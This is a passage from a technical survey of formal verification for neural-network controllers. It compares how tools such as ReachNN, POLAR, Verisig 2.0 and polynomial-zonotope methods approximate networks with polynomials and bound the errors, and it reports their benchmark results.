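2. Find the steepest slope that the activation function has on those intervals, and multiply it by ‖W‖. In a ReLU layer, drop the rows of W that belong to units whose weighted sum is never positive on D, because these units always output zero.
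3. Multiply the running product by this number.
4. Compute intervals for the layer's outputs and move on to the next layer.

For instance, if the weighted sums of a sigmoid layer all lie between 2 and 3, the slope is at most 0.105 instead of 0.25. But the algorithm uses the steepest slope over all units in the layer, so a single unit with a weighted sum near zero brings the factor back to 0.25.

The result can be far too large even so, because the product assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Consider the network

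κ(x) = 0.1·max(2x₁, 0) + 2·max(0.1x₂, 0).

For positive states, the network's output is 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂, which has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.28. The weight matrices of the first and second layers have norms 2 and 2.0025, so the product of the norms is about 4.0, roughly 14 times the actual constant. Both error bounds in ReachNN are proportional to the Lipschitz constant L or contain a term that is, so using this product for L makes the bound, or that term, about 14 times larger.

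### The bound from the degree alone

We can bound the approximation error from L and the degrees without evaluating the network. The easiest derivation treats the Bernstein weights as probabilities. If we toss a coin dⱼ times for each variable j, with probability sⱼ of heads, and let kⱼ be the number of heads, then the probability of getting grid point gₖ is the weight that the formula gives to κ(gₖ). So p(x) is the average output of the network at a random grid point Y chosen this way.

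The average position of Y is x itself. In coordinate j, its variance is wⱼ²sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)/dⱼ, which is at most wⱼ²/(4dⱼ). The error at x is at most the average of |κ(Y) − κ(x)|, and this is at most L times the average distance between Y and x. Since an average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance,

|κ(x) − p(x)| ≤ (L/2)·√(Σⱼ wⱼ²/dⱼ) ≤ (L/2)·√(Σⱼ 1/dⱼ)·w,

where w is the largest width of the box. Huang and colleagues use the right-hand form. The middle form is tighter for a box that is wide in only one direction. Gonska, Prestin and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Approximation by Bernstein Operators in Hölder Norms*, trace the one-variable version to a paper by Kac from 1938.

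Take L = 5, a box 0.2 wide in each of two variables, and degree 3. The bound is

2.5 × √(2/3) × 0.2 ≈ 0.41.

The cubic, with 16 coefficients, has an error bound only 1.7 times smaller than that of a constant polynomial equal to the network's output at the centre of the box. The constant's error is at most 0.71, because no state in the box is further than 0.141 from the centre. Reducing the Bernstein error bound to 0.01 would take degree 5,000 in each variable, or about 25 million coefficients.

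The formula gives a loose bound for most controllers because it has to hold for every function with the given L, including ones that are much more jagged on a small box. On the tanh chord, the bound is 0.086, while the true error is 0.0036. ReachNN therefore uses the formula mainly to indicate what degree might be needed, and computes the bound it passes to Flow* by sampling.

### The bound from samples

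ReachNN divides D into a grid of cells, with Nⱼ cells along axis j, and computes |κ(c) − p(c)| at the centre c of every cell. This grid is separate from the one ReachNN used to build p, and is usually much finer.

Sampling by itself proves nothing about the states between the centres. The Lipschitz constant closes this gap. For any x in the cell with centre c,

|κ(x) − p(x)| ≤ |κ(x) − κ(c)| + |κ(c) − p(c)| + |p(c) − p(x)|.

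The distance from x to c is at most half the cell's diagonal. The first term is therefore at most L times half the diagonal. If the polynomial also has the Lipschitz constant L, the same holds for the last term. Together they give

|κ(x) − p(x)| ≤ (largest error at a cell centre) + L·√(Σⱼ (wⱼ/Nⱼ)²).

The square root is the length of the cell's diagonal, and L times this length is the sampling term. The bound exceeds the true largest error by no more than the sampling term, so it converges to the true error as the cells shrink. The user chooses a precision δ, and ReachNN sets

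Nⱼ = L·wⱼ·√n/δ, rounded up,

which keeps the sampling term at or below δ. It repeats this calculation at every control step, because the box changes.

With L = 5, two variables and a width of 0.2, a precision of 0.01 requires 142 cells per axis, or 20,164 samples in total. A computer can evaluate a small network that many times very quickly. With four variables, the same precision requires 200 cells per axis, or 1.6 billion samples for a single control step.

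The sample count grows with the n-th power of L/δ. If the layer-by-layer calculation overestimates L by a factor of 14, ReachNN takes about 200 times as many samples as necessary with two variables and about 40,000 times as many with four. Raising the degree of p doesn't reduce the sample count, since the sampling term doesn't depend on the degree.

Huang and colleagues show the effect of a large L using a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. The computed constant for one ReLU controller was 874.5. The initial box is 0.05 wide in each variable, so reducing the sampling term to 0.01 would require about 6 × 10¹⁵ samples. The error bound grew quickly, and the analysis became useless by the tenth of 25 control steps. They then retrained the network to have a smaller constant.

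Much of the sampling term comes from treating κ and p as unrelated. The inequality adds the steepest slope of the network to the steepest slope of the polynomial, which allows for one rising while the other falls. But p approximates κ, so their slopes are usually similar and nearly cancel in κ − p. The interval method lost the cancellation between plant and controller in the same way. For tanh on [0.4, 0.6], the two slopes add up to at most 1.71 in this calculation, but the slope of the difference between tanh and its chord is at most 0.074. Proving the smaller bound would reduce the number of cells needed by a factor of 23.

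The argument works for any polynomial p with a known Lipschitz constant on D, including one produced by Sherlock's regression. The sampled bound could therefore certify a least-squares fit to a tanh network, though it would need as many samples as it does for a Bernstein polynomial.

### Does the polynomial inherit the constant?

The derivation assumed that p has the same Lipschitz constant as the network. Huang and colleagues justify this with a theorem from Brown, Elliott and Paget's *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function* (1987). Gonska and colleagues state that theorem for functions of one variable on [0, 1], as does *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* (Başcanbaz-Tunca, Erençin and İnce-İlarslan, 2016), but a controller usually has several input variables.

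The following check of that step is a new calculation, not a published finding. Take the function max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square. A small ReLU network can compute it, as max(x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, since its value changes by no more than the larger of the changes in x₁ and x₂. At the four corners it equals 0, 1, 1 and 1, so its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is

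p(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

The gradient of p is (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁). At the origin this is (1, 1), which has length √2. The polynomial's Lipschitz constant is therefore √2, larger than the network's.

The step can therefore fail with two or more variables when distance is Euclidean, but this example does not show that any published error bound or verification result is false. The sampled bound still holds here, because the true error never exceeds 0.25 and the largest error at a cell centre plus the sampling term is always at least as large as the true error.

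The proof is easy to repair. Along a single axis, the Bernstein polynomial does inherit the constant, because its partial derivative with respect to xⱼ is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring grid points in direction j, none of which exceeds L in size. The gradient therefore has n entries of size at most L, so its length is at most √n·L. The Bernstein polynomial of max(x₁, …, xₙ) reaches this bound at the origin for every n, so no smaller factor works in general. Başcanbaz-Tunca and colleagues prove that, for a family of two-variable polynomials on a triangle, the constant also carries over if distance is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates.

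With √n·L for the polynomial and L for the network, the sampling term grows by a factor of (1 + √n)/2. For L = 5, a width of 0.2 and a precision of 0.01, the sample counts become:

| State variables | Factor | Samples, published formula | Samples, repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 20,164 | 29,241 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 5.3 million | 13.3 million |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.6 billion | 8.1 billion |

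A verifier can often avoid a larger error bound, since p is known explicitly. Let Mⱼ be the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points in direction j. Then M = √(Σⱼ Mⱼ²) is a valid Lipschitz constant for p, and finding the slopes takes only subtractions and divisions of values ReachNN already has. The sampling term becomes (L + M)/2 times the diagonal. When the layer-by-layer calculation greatly overestimates L, M is likely to be well below L, which makes the repaired term smaller than the published one.

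### Benchmark results

Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN on six plants with two to four state variables, each with a ReLU, a sigmoid, a tanh and a mixed controller. ReachNN had to prove that the system lies in a goal set after a given number of control steps. It succeeded for 16 of the 24 controllers, including all six ReLU networks and four of the six mixed ones. No other tool in the comparison could analyse the mixed networks.

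On the ReLU networks, ReachNN used polynomials of degree 1 in each variable and Sherlock used degree 2.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | ReachNN error bound | ReachNN time (s) | Sherlock time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 35 | 0.0010 | 3,184 | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.0091 | 128 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 0.0205 | 982 | 139 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.0049 | 396 | 19 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.0040 | 5,487 | 12 |
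| 6 (Tora) | 4 | 10 | 0.0097 | 7,842 | 33 |

Sherlock was 7 to 457 times faster, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of samples. These times depend heavily on the chosen precision, which was 0.001 for benchmark 1 and 0.01 for benchmark 2. With two variables, a tenfold finer precision requires a hundred times as many samples on the same box.

On benchmarks 1, 2, 4 and 5, the error bound is just below the precision the user requested. On benchmark 1, for example, it is 0.0009995 for a requested 0.001. The bound therefore consists almost entirely of the sampling term, and the polynomial was far more accurate than ReachNN could prove. Using the repaired formula with the same samples would raise the benchmark 1 bound to about 0.0012, which is unlikely to matter unless the proof had very little margin.

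Huang and colleagues also measured the errors directly at many sample points on the initial box of benchmark 2. The errors were around 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks and around 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network, whose bound in the table is 0.0091. The ReLU error is about what rounding alone would produce, probably because the whole box lies within one linear region of the network and a Bernstein polynomial reproduces a linear function exactly. Sherlock's integer program can detect this linearity because it uses the structure of the ReLU units. The sampled bound can't reflect it because it uses only L, which is the same for a straight line and a zigzag of equal steepness.

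The sampling term is sometimes the smaller part of the error bound. For the tanh controller of benchmark 1, the precision was 0.005 and the bound was 0.0117, so at least 0.0067 came from errors that ReachNN measured at cell centres. A more accurate polynomial would have tightened this bound. ReachNN failed to prove that this controller reaches the goal.

ReachNN was compared with Verisig on the twelve sigmoid and tanh controllers. Verisig turns each neuron into a differential equation and analyses the network and plant as one system. Each tool verified six of the twelve controllers. Only ReachNN verified the sigmoid controllers of benchmarks 1 and 2, and only Verisig verified the sigmoid and tanh controllers of benchmark 6. On the four that both verified, Verisig took between 7 and 27 seconds and ReachNN took between 244 and 1,481 seconds.

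ReachNN returned "No" rather than "Unknown" for the two controllers of benchmark 6 that only Verisig verified. Since Verisig proved that both reach the goal, a "No" from ReachNN does not prove that the system fails. It may only mean that the computed sets had grown too large.

### Faster sampling in ReachNN*

The samples don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can evaluate many of them at once. ReachNN*, a 2020 tool by Fan, Huang and colleagues, does this. It also offers retraining and checks that the system avoids unsafe states on the way to the goal. Without retraining, it was between 7 and 422 times faster than the original ReachNN on the same desktop computer, though the original did not use the computer's graphics card.

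On the ReLU controller of benchmark 1, the time fell from 3,184 seconds to 26, which is less than Sherlock's 41. On benchmark 2 it fell from 128 seconds to 5. The two largest speedups, 422 and 334 times, were on the sigmoid and tanh controllers of benchmark 6, which has four state variables, but the answer for both was still "No". On the ReLU controller of the same benchmark, ReachNN* took 1,126 seconds, about 34 times as long as Sherlock.

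A faster processor doesn't tighten the error bound for a given number of samples. In one test, a mixed controller for the plant of benchmark 1 had to reach the goal while avoiding an obstacle. ReachNN* ran for 12,718 seconds and returned "Unknown", because the computed sets touched the obstacle or only partly overlapped the goal.

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) later compared ReachNN* with its own tool, BBReach, and found BBReach on a single core up to 2,500 times faster than ReachNN* on 32 cores. BBReach's developers made this comparison, but a large gap is plausible because ReachNN*'s sample count rises quickly. With four state variables, reducing the sampling term by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples by 10,000, far more than the graphics processor's speed-up can offset.

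## Building the polynomial layer by layer through the network

Sherlock and ReachNN approximate the controller as a whole. ReachNN's sample count then grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Sherlock's integer program is exact only for ReLU units. POLAR approximates each neuron separately. A neuron applies its activation function to a single number, the weighted sum z of its inputs, so POLAR only has to approximate functions of one variable, however many state variables the plant has. It then substitutes these polynomials into one another, layer by layer, to obtain a polynomial for the whole network.

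Having only one variable greatly reduces the number of samples needed. In the earlier example with four state variables, ReachNN needed 1.6 billion samples to reach a precision of 0.01. For a tanh neuron whose weighted sum ranges over an interval of width 2, the same formula gives 200 samples.

### POLAR's algorithm

At the start of a control step, the flowpipe computation supplies the current state as a Taylor model in the initial state x₀. For each layer of the network, Huang and colleagues then do the following:

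1. Multiply the Taylor models of the previous layer's outputs by the weights and add the biases. This gives a Taylor model of the weighted sum z for each neuron.
2. Use interval arithmetic to find an interval [a, b] that contains z.
3. Compute two polynomials of degree k for the activation function on [a, b]: a Taylor expansion around the centre and a Bernstein polynomial. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at its kink, so there only the Bernstein polynomial is available.
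4. Bound the error of each polynomial on [a, b]. For the Taylor expansion, the bound comes from the size of the next derivative. For the Bernstein polynomial, it comes from samples and a Lipschitz constant, as in ReachNN.
5. Insert the Taylor model of z into each polynomial. Drop the terms of degree above k, and add their range and the error from step 4 to the remainder.
6. Keep whichever result has the narrower remainder, and pass it to the next layer.

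After the last layer, the result is a Taylor model of the control input in terms of x₀, which the flowpipe computation uses for the next stretch of the plant's motion.

Each activation polynomial is valid only on its own interval [a, b], and step 2 guarantees that z stays inside it. ReachNN's Lipschitz argument also holds here without correction, because each activation function has only one variable.

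The composed polynomials still depend on all the state variables, but for a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose controller has 192 hidden neurons, each with its own polynomial. POLAR also processes the hidden layers only once when a controller has several outputs, whereas ReachNN* accepts only controllers with a single output.

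Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them at the same time. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the tool that adds this parallel processing.

### ReLU units

For a ReLU unit, the error has an exact formula, so sampling is unnecessary. An error arises only if a < 0 < b, because otherwise the unit is linear on [a, b] and the Bernstein polynomial reproduces it exactly.

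In that case the Bernstein polynomial p never falls below the ReLU function. As in the derivation of ReachNN's error bound, p(z) is the average ReLU output at random grid points whose average position is z. Because ReLU is convex, this average is at least the ReLU output at z.

The gap between p and ReLU is widest at the kink. To the left of zero, ReLU is zero and the gap is p itself, which never decreases. To the right, the gap is p(z) − z, which never increases because the slope of p is at most 1. The largest gap is therefore p(0). POLAR shifts the polynomial down by half of this and uses

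p(z) − p(0)/2 with the remainder [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

On the interval [−1, 1], with s = (z + 1)/2, the first few degrees give:

| Degree | Shifted polynomial | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5z + 0.25 | ±0.25 |
| 2 | s² − 0.125 | ±0.125 |
| 3 | s² − 0.125 | ±0.125 |
| 4 | 2s³ − s⁴ − 0.094 | ±0.094 |

Degree 3 brings no improvement at all. Its grid points are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, where ReLU equals 0, 0, 1/3 and 1, and the Bernstein formula gives

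3s²(1 − s)·(1/3) + s³ = s²,

which is the degree-2 polynomial again. Degree 5 likewise repeats degree 4. A higher degree never makes the Bernstein error of a convex function larger, but it doesn't always make it smaller.

The shift halves the error. Without it, a symmetric remainder around the quadratic Bernstein polynomial would have to be at least ±0.25. The shifted polynomial is still not optimal, since the best quadratic on this interval has an error of ±0.0625.

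Treating the neurons separately can also loosen the error bound. Consider the network max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), which always returns x. On [−1, 1], its two neurons have the degree-2 polynomials ((1 + x)/2)² − 0.125 and ((1 − x)/2)² − 0.125. Their difference is exactly x, so the surrogate has no error. But each neuron has a remainder of ±0.125, and subtracting one interval from the other gives an error bound of ±0.25.

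The two errors are actually equal at every x and cancel, but the remainders don't include this information. Sherlock's integer program contains both neurons together, so it would find an error of practically zero.

### Choosing the polynomial after composition

POLAR compares the Taylor and Bernstein polynomials only after inserting the Taylor model of z, because the output's remainder depends on each polynomial's slope as well as its error. If z has a remainder of ±r and the polynomial has slope c, the output has a remainder of roughly ±cr plus the polynomial's own error. A slightly less accurate polynomial can therefore give a narrower remainder if it is less steep.

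Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two cubic polynomials for the sigmoid. One has a slope of 0.25 at zero and an error interval 0.00027 wide. The other has a slope of 0.24855 and an error interval 0.00048 wide. The incoming remainder of ±0.1 contributes about 0.025, far more than either polynomial's own error.

The published remainders after composition are about ±0.047 for the first polynomial and ±0.025 for the second. A new, unpublished hand calculation gives about ±0.026 for the first, so the second polynomial's remainder is narrower by only one or two per cent, rather than almost half. The example shows that the ranking of the polynomials can change, but not that choosing between them after composition makes a large difference.

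### Symbolic remainders

When a Taylor model passes through a layer, the weights mix the remainders of different neurons. Plain Taylor model arithmetic encloses the result in a new box after every layer, so the wrapping effect also occurs inside the network.

Take a layer with two neurons that computes e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are incoming errors between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose both neurons are ReLU units on their linear, increasing part, so that they pass the sums on unchanged. Each output error is then between −0.2 and 0.2. A second layer with the same weights adds these two errors to get its first output. Working with intervals gives ±0.4, but the true sum is

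(e₁ + e₂) + (e₁ − e₂) = 2e₁,

which stays within ±0.2. After ten such layers the interval calculation gives ±102.4, while the true errors stay within ±3.2.

POLAR avoids much of this growth by storing a remainder as a matrix and a box, without multiplying them. Let I be the box of incoming remainders, W the layer's weight matrix and Q the diagonal matrix with the linear coefficients of the activation polynomials. The linear part of the layer turns I into QW·I. POLAR stores the matrix QW and the original box I separately. The next layer multiplies the stored matrix by Q₂W₂, which gives

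Q₂W₂Q₁W₁·I₁.

The matrices can cancel exactly before the calculation switches to intervals. Huang and colleagues adapted this technique, which they call a symbolic remainder, from a method for differential equations.

Each layer also creates new errors, from approximating its activation functions and from the terms of degree two and above. For those higher-degree terms, POLAR has to evaluate the remainder as an interval. It then stores the new errors as another box with its own matrix. Every layer has to update the matrices of all earlier layers, so the extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

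Huang and colleagues measured the benefit on the quadrotor, whose controller uses sigmoid units. The table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control steps.

| Initial radius | Degree | Taylor only | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein option | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 0.0023 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.00022 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 |
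| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.0047 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. At radius 0.1 and degree 3, they make the remainder about eight times narrower and reduce the run time from 352 to 287 seconds, because the flowpipe computation is faster on tighter sets.

The Bernstein option matters mainly when the sets are wide. In the largest problem, POLAR used a Bernstein polynomial for only 3.25% of the neurons, but the run failed without that option. On narrow intervals both polynomials are accurate, but the Taylor expansion's error bound, which is computed from the derivative, is tighter than the Bernstein polynomial's, which is computed from samples. These results come from a sigmoid controller, so they are weak evidence about ReLU networks, where POLAR has no Taylor alternative.

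### Verisig 2.0 and polynomial zonotopes

Other tools also process the network layer by layer, but they differ in how they represent the error and how much of the dependence between variables they keep.

*Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) replaced the original Verisig's differential equations with a Taylor series of each neuron's activation function. It used Taylor's theorem to bound the series' error from the range of the neuron's input. On the paper's benchmarks, this scaled about ten times better without losing precision.

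They also tried bounding the sigmoid between piecewise linear functions and solving an integer program, much as Sherlock does for ReLU. For small networks with few inputs, this worked about as well as Taylor models. With larger networks, more inputs or wider input sets, it became much slower, and approximating the sigmoid caused larger errors.

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, adds two techniques to control the remainder, preconditioning and shrink wrapping. Preconditioning writes the Taylor model in coordinates where a box fits the error more closely. Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial part slightly so that it also covers the remainder, which makes the separate interval unnecessary. Verisig 2.0 requires smooth activation functions, so it can't analyse ReLU networks. Its remainders can still grow quickly. Huang and colleagues report that on POLAR's quadrotor, the remainders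 reached 10¹⁵ by the fourth control step.

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use a different format for the sets. A polynomial zonotope has the form

c + (polynomial terms in α₁, …, αₚ) + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q,

where every α and β lies between −1 and 1, and c and the g's are fixed vectors. The same α can appear in several terms and several coordinates, so the α's record how the coordinates depend on one another. Each β appears in only one term. The β terms hold the errors, as the remainder does in a Taylor model, but a single β can affect several coordinates at once. The errors therefore form a zonotope instead of a box, and linear relations between them survive a multiplication by weights. POLAR's symbolic remainders have the same effect inside the network, but POLAR encloses them in an interval at the network's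 output.

For each neuron, Kochdumper and colleagues compute a quadratic polynomial by regression on ten samples, by a Taylor expansion, or, for ReLU, from a closed formula. For ReLU on an interval [l, u] around zero, the formula is

u(z − l)²/(u − l)².

On [−1, 1] the formula gives ((z + 1)/2)², again the quadratic Bernstein polynomial. The formula works less well on lopsided intervals such as [−0.1, 1], where its error range is about 0.21 wide, compared with 0.09 for the straight line through the endpoints. In the experiments, the formula usually gave tighter results than regression for ReLU, and regression usually did better than the Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh.

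They bound the error of a ReLU polynomial exactly by treating the two linear parts separately. For sigmoid and tanh, they use samples but bound the slope of the difference between the activation function and the polynomial, whereas ReachNN adds the two slopes. For the chord of tanh on [0.4, 0.6], the bound on the slope of the difference is at most 0.79, compared with 1.71 for the sum.

Inserting a polynomial zonotope into a quadratic preserves the α terms exactly, but not the β terms. Take z = α + 0.1β, so that

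z² = α² + 0.2αβ + 0.01β².

The term α² stays. The method replaces the product αβ with a new, independent variable β′ and replaces β² with 0.5 + 0.5β″, which gives

α² + 0.2β′ + 0.005 + 0.005β″.

At α = 0 the middle term vanishes and the true value is at most 0.01, but the enclosure reaches 0.21 because it no longer includes that term's dependence on α. Treating β as another α would keep that dependence, but the number of terms would grow faster.

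The number of terms is a problem. Each quadratic layer doubles the degree, so four layers produce polynomials of degree 16, which can have about 30 million coefficients in 12 variables. Kochdumper and colleagues merge terms that have the same powers of the α's, without losing any information. If that isn't enough, they apply order reduction, which replaces some of the terms with a simpler enclosing set.

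Order reduction keeps the size of the terms it removes, but discards the information about which α produced them. Suppose a state variable contains 0.02α₁³ and the control input contains −0.02α₁³. The two terms cancel when the plant adds them. But if order reduction first encloses both in a box, each becomes an unknown number between −0.02 and 0.02, and their sum can be anything between −0.04 and 0.04. POLAR's degree cap discards the same kind of information when it moves high-degree terms into the remainder.

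Removing small terms need not do much harm. In an experiment with tanh classifiers, where every layer adds about 200 error terms, Xie and Alanwar found that a limit of 128 terms reduced the share of the input area they could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest also limiting growth by replacing quadratics in the later layers with linear functions, which add no new α terms.

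Polynomial zonotopes also preserve the link between state and input when the calculation moves from the network to the plant, because the sets of states and inputs use the same α's. Wang and colleagues nevertheless class the method as only enclosing the range of states, because its variables are not those of the initial state. The distinction is fair but need not affect a safety proof, which requires only that the set contain every reachable state. If a tool instead converts between Taylor models and ordinary zonotopes in every control step, the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless, according to *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*.

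### Taylor against Chebyshev

In a preprint, Xie and Alanwar work out how wide a neuron's input interval can become before a Taylor expansion around the interval's centre fails. They also compare Taylor expansions with Chebyshev interpolation.

Write the interval as [m − w, m + w], with centre m and half-width w. The Chebyshev interpolant of degree N is the polynomial that agrees with the activation function at the N + 1 points

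m + w·cos((2i + 1)π/(2N + 2)), for i = 0, …, N.

The Chebyshev points cover the whole interval and lie closer together near its ends. If D is the largest absolute value of the (N+1)-th derivative on the interval, the Taylor error is at most D·w^(N+1)/(N+1)!, and the Chebyshev error is at most that bound divided by 2^N. At degree 4, the Chebyshev bound is one-sixteenth of the Taylor bound.

On wide intervals the difference is much larger, for a reason that only complex numbers reveal. The sigmoid gate σ(z/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−z/τ)) is smooth for every real z. The parameter τ, called the temperature, sets how sharply the gate switches, with small values giving a sharp switch. At the complex numbers z = ±iπτ the denominator is zero and the function is infinite. Such a point is a singularity. A Taylor series around m converges only inside the circle that reaches the nearest singularity, and for the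 gate the radius of this circle is

d = √(m² + π²τ²).

For tanh(z/τ), π becomes π/2. The Taylor expansion's radius of convergence is smallest at m = 0, where the gate switches.

Xie and Alanwar's theorem covers functions whose nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles off the real axis, as they are for sigmoid and tanh. Suppose the error has to stay below some tolerance. For large N, the widest interval on which a Taylor polynomial of degree N can meet the tolerance has a half-width of about

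d · tolerance^(1/N)

at most. For a tolerance below 1 this is always less than d, and beyond d a higher degree makes the error larger. A Chebyshev interpolant can meet the tolerance on an interval of any width if its degree is high enough. For wide intervals, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

The Chebyshev error shrinks at each degree by a factor that depends on an ellipse around the interval. The ellipse has to exclude the singularities, but unlike the Taylor circle it can be long and thin. For a singularity directly above the centre, the error falls roughly like ρ^(−N), where

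ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This number exceeds 1 for every w. When w equals d, raising the degree no longer shrinks the Taylor error, but it still reduces the Chebyshev error by a factor of about 2.4 per degree.

For the ordinary sigmoid on [−4, 4], the half-width of 4 is larger than d = π. Xie and Alanwar measured these errors:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
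| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Switching from Taylor to Bernstein polynomials, as POLAR can, would reduce the error a lot on this interval. At degree 4, though, the Chebyshev error is a third of the Bernstein error, and Chebyshev's advantage grows with the degree.

The same theory explains why the Taylor enclosure of the Runge function, 1/(1 + 25x²), on [−1, 1] was so much wider than the Chebyshev enclosure in the earlier comparison at degree 10. The function has singularities at ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| < 0.2. At x = 1, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is about −9.4 million, while the function is 0.038.

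A verifier needs a proven error bound as well as a small error. Xie and Alanwar calculate several valid bounds for each polynomial and use the smallest. For the ordinary sigmoid on intervals centred at zero, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the largest half-width they could certify with Taylor polynomials was 1.42 at degree 16 and about 2.4 at degree 48, and it always stayed below π. Chebyshev interpolants passed π at about degree 20 and reached 5.1 at degree 32 and 5.7 at degree 48. Between degrees 32 and 48, the provable width therefore grew more slowly than the theorem's linear rate.

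### What the choice of basis changes in a control loop

The advantage is much smaller in complete control loops. Xie and Alanwar ran both versions with the same set format and degree 4, and measured the largest initial set that each could follow to the end of the run. All these results are for discrete-time plant models.

| System | Chebyshev limit divided by Taylor limit |
|---|---|
| Oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
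| Oscillator with sigmoid-gated damping | 1.09–1.16 |
| Tora, sigmoid and tanh controllers | 1.25–1.67 |
| Cruise control, tanh controller | 1.05 |
| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Orbital motion | 1.02 |
| Polynomial plants | 1.000 |

A small advantage can still decide whether a proof succeeds. For both oscillators, Xie and Alanwar chose an initial set between the two limits. The Taylor sets grew out of control at steps 17 and 21 of 100, and the result was UNKNOWN. The Chebyshev version proved that the system stays within its bounds and reaches its goal. Because they picked these initial sets to demonstrate the difference, the examples don't show that it often matters.

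Splitting the initial set is an alternative. On the oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²), just below the Chebyshev limit, the Taylor version succeeded after one split but took twice the computing time.

On Tora, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions gave the same sets to eight significant digits when they started from the published initial set. Their results differed only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged it. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version completed all ten steps for initial sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With the tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times. But the largest initial set that could be proved safe was the same for both versions under the published requirement that every state variable stay within [−2, 2]. As the initial set grows, the true trajectories leave that region before the approximation error becomes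 important.

The ratios stay far below 16 partly because the method encloses part of the error in a box after every step, which adds the same wrapping error whichever polynomial it uses. The ratios also depend on how tight the error bounds are. In Xie and Alanwar's first experiments, the ratios were between 1.33 and 1.38, but the Taylor bounds were then 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors on the gates. With tighter Taylor bounds, the ratios fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. A tool that uses loose remainders could therefore gain as much from tightening them as from changing its polynomials.

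For some functions, the choice of basis can't matter much. On polynomial plants, which need no approximation, the two versions gave bit-identical results in 280 paired runs. Sine, cosine and the exponential have no finite singularities, so their Taylor series converge everywhere, and Chebyshev interpolation can increase the certifiable width by a factor of at most 2. In the orbital problem, the singularity lies on the real axis outside the interval and moves further from the centre as the interval widens, so it sets no fixed limit.

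The range of each neuron's input also affects how much wider the Taylor enclosure is than the Chebyshev enclosure. On random tanh layers with 16 neurons, it was 1.02 times as wide when the inputs had a half-width of 0.5, but 13 times as wide at a half-width of 4. Over two to four layers, the ratio settled at about 1.3.

ReLU networks gain nothing from Chebyshev interpolation, because the ReLU's kink on the real line prevents the rapid convergence the theorem describes. With a ReLU controller in the loop, Xie and Alanwar measured a ratio of 1.000, and on separate ReLU layers the Chebyshev version did slightly worse than the Taylor one.

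## Computing reachable sets over many control steps

A surrogate covers one control step, so the verifier has to build a chain of them to prove something about a whole run. The errors from each step carry over into the next. Most of the benchmark runs below have between 10 and 150 control steps.

### The full loop

The verifier starts with the initial set, written as a Taylor model in the initial state x₀. In every control step it then does the following:

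1. Enclose the current set in a box D.
2. Build a polynomial p and an interval I such that κ(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D.
3. Insert the Taylor model of the current set into p and add I. This gives a Taylor model of the control input.
4. Add the input to the state as an extra variable with du/dt = 0, and integrate the plant up to the next reading. A flowpipe tool does this in short substeps, each of which produces one flowpipe.
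5. Compare every flowpipe with the unsafe set. If one of them touches it, stop and return UNKNOWN.
6. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the end of the control step and drop the extra variable. The result is the current set for the next control step.

If the task includes a goal, the verifier also checks whether the final set lies inside it. Layer-by-layer tools such as POLAR bound the input of each neuron and don't need the box in step 1.

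The surrogate also has to cover any conversion between the plant and the network, because these conversions are part of κ. In a spacecraft docking task that Wang and colleagues use, the network receives the scaled position and velocity, the speed, and a speed limit that depends on the position. A tanh function maps the network's two outputs into the range from −1 to 1.

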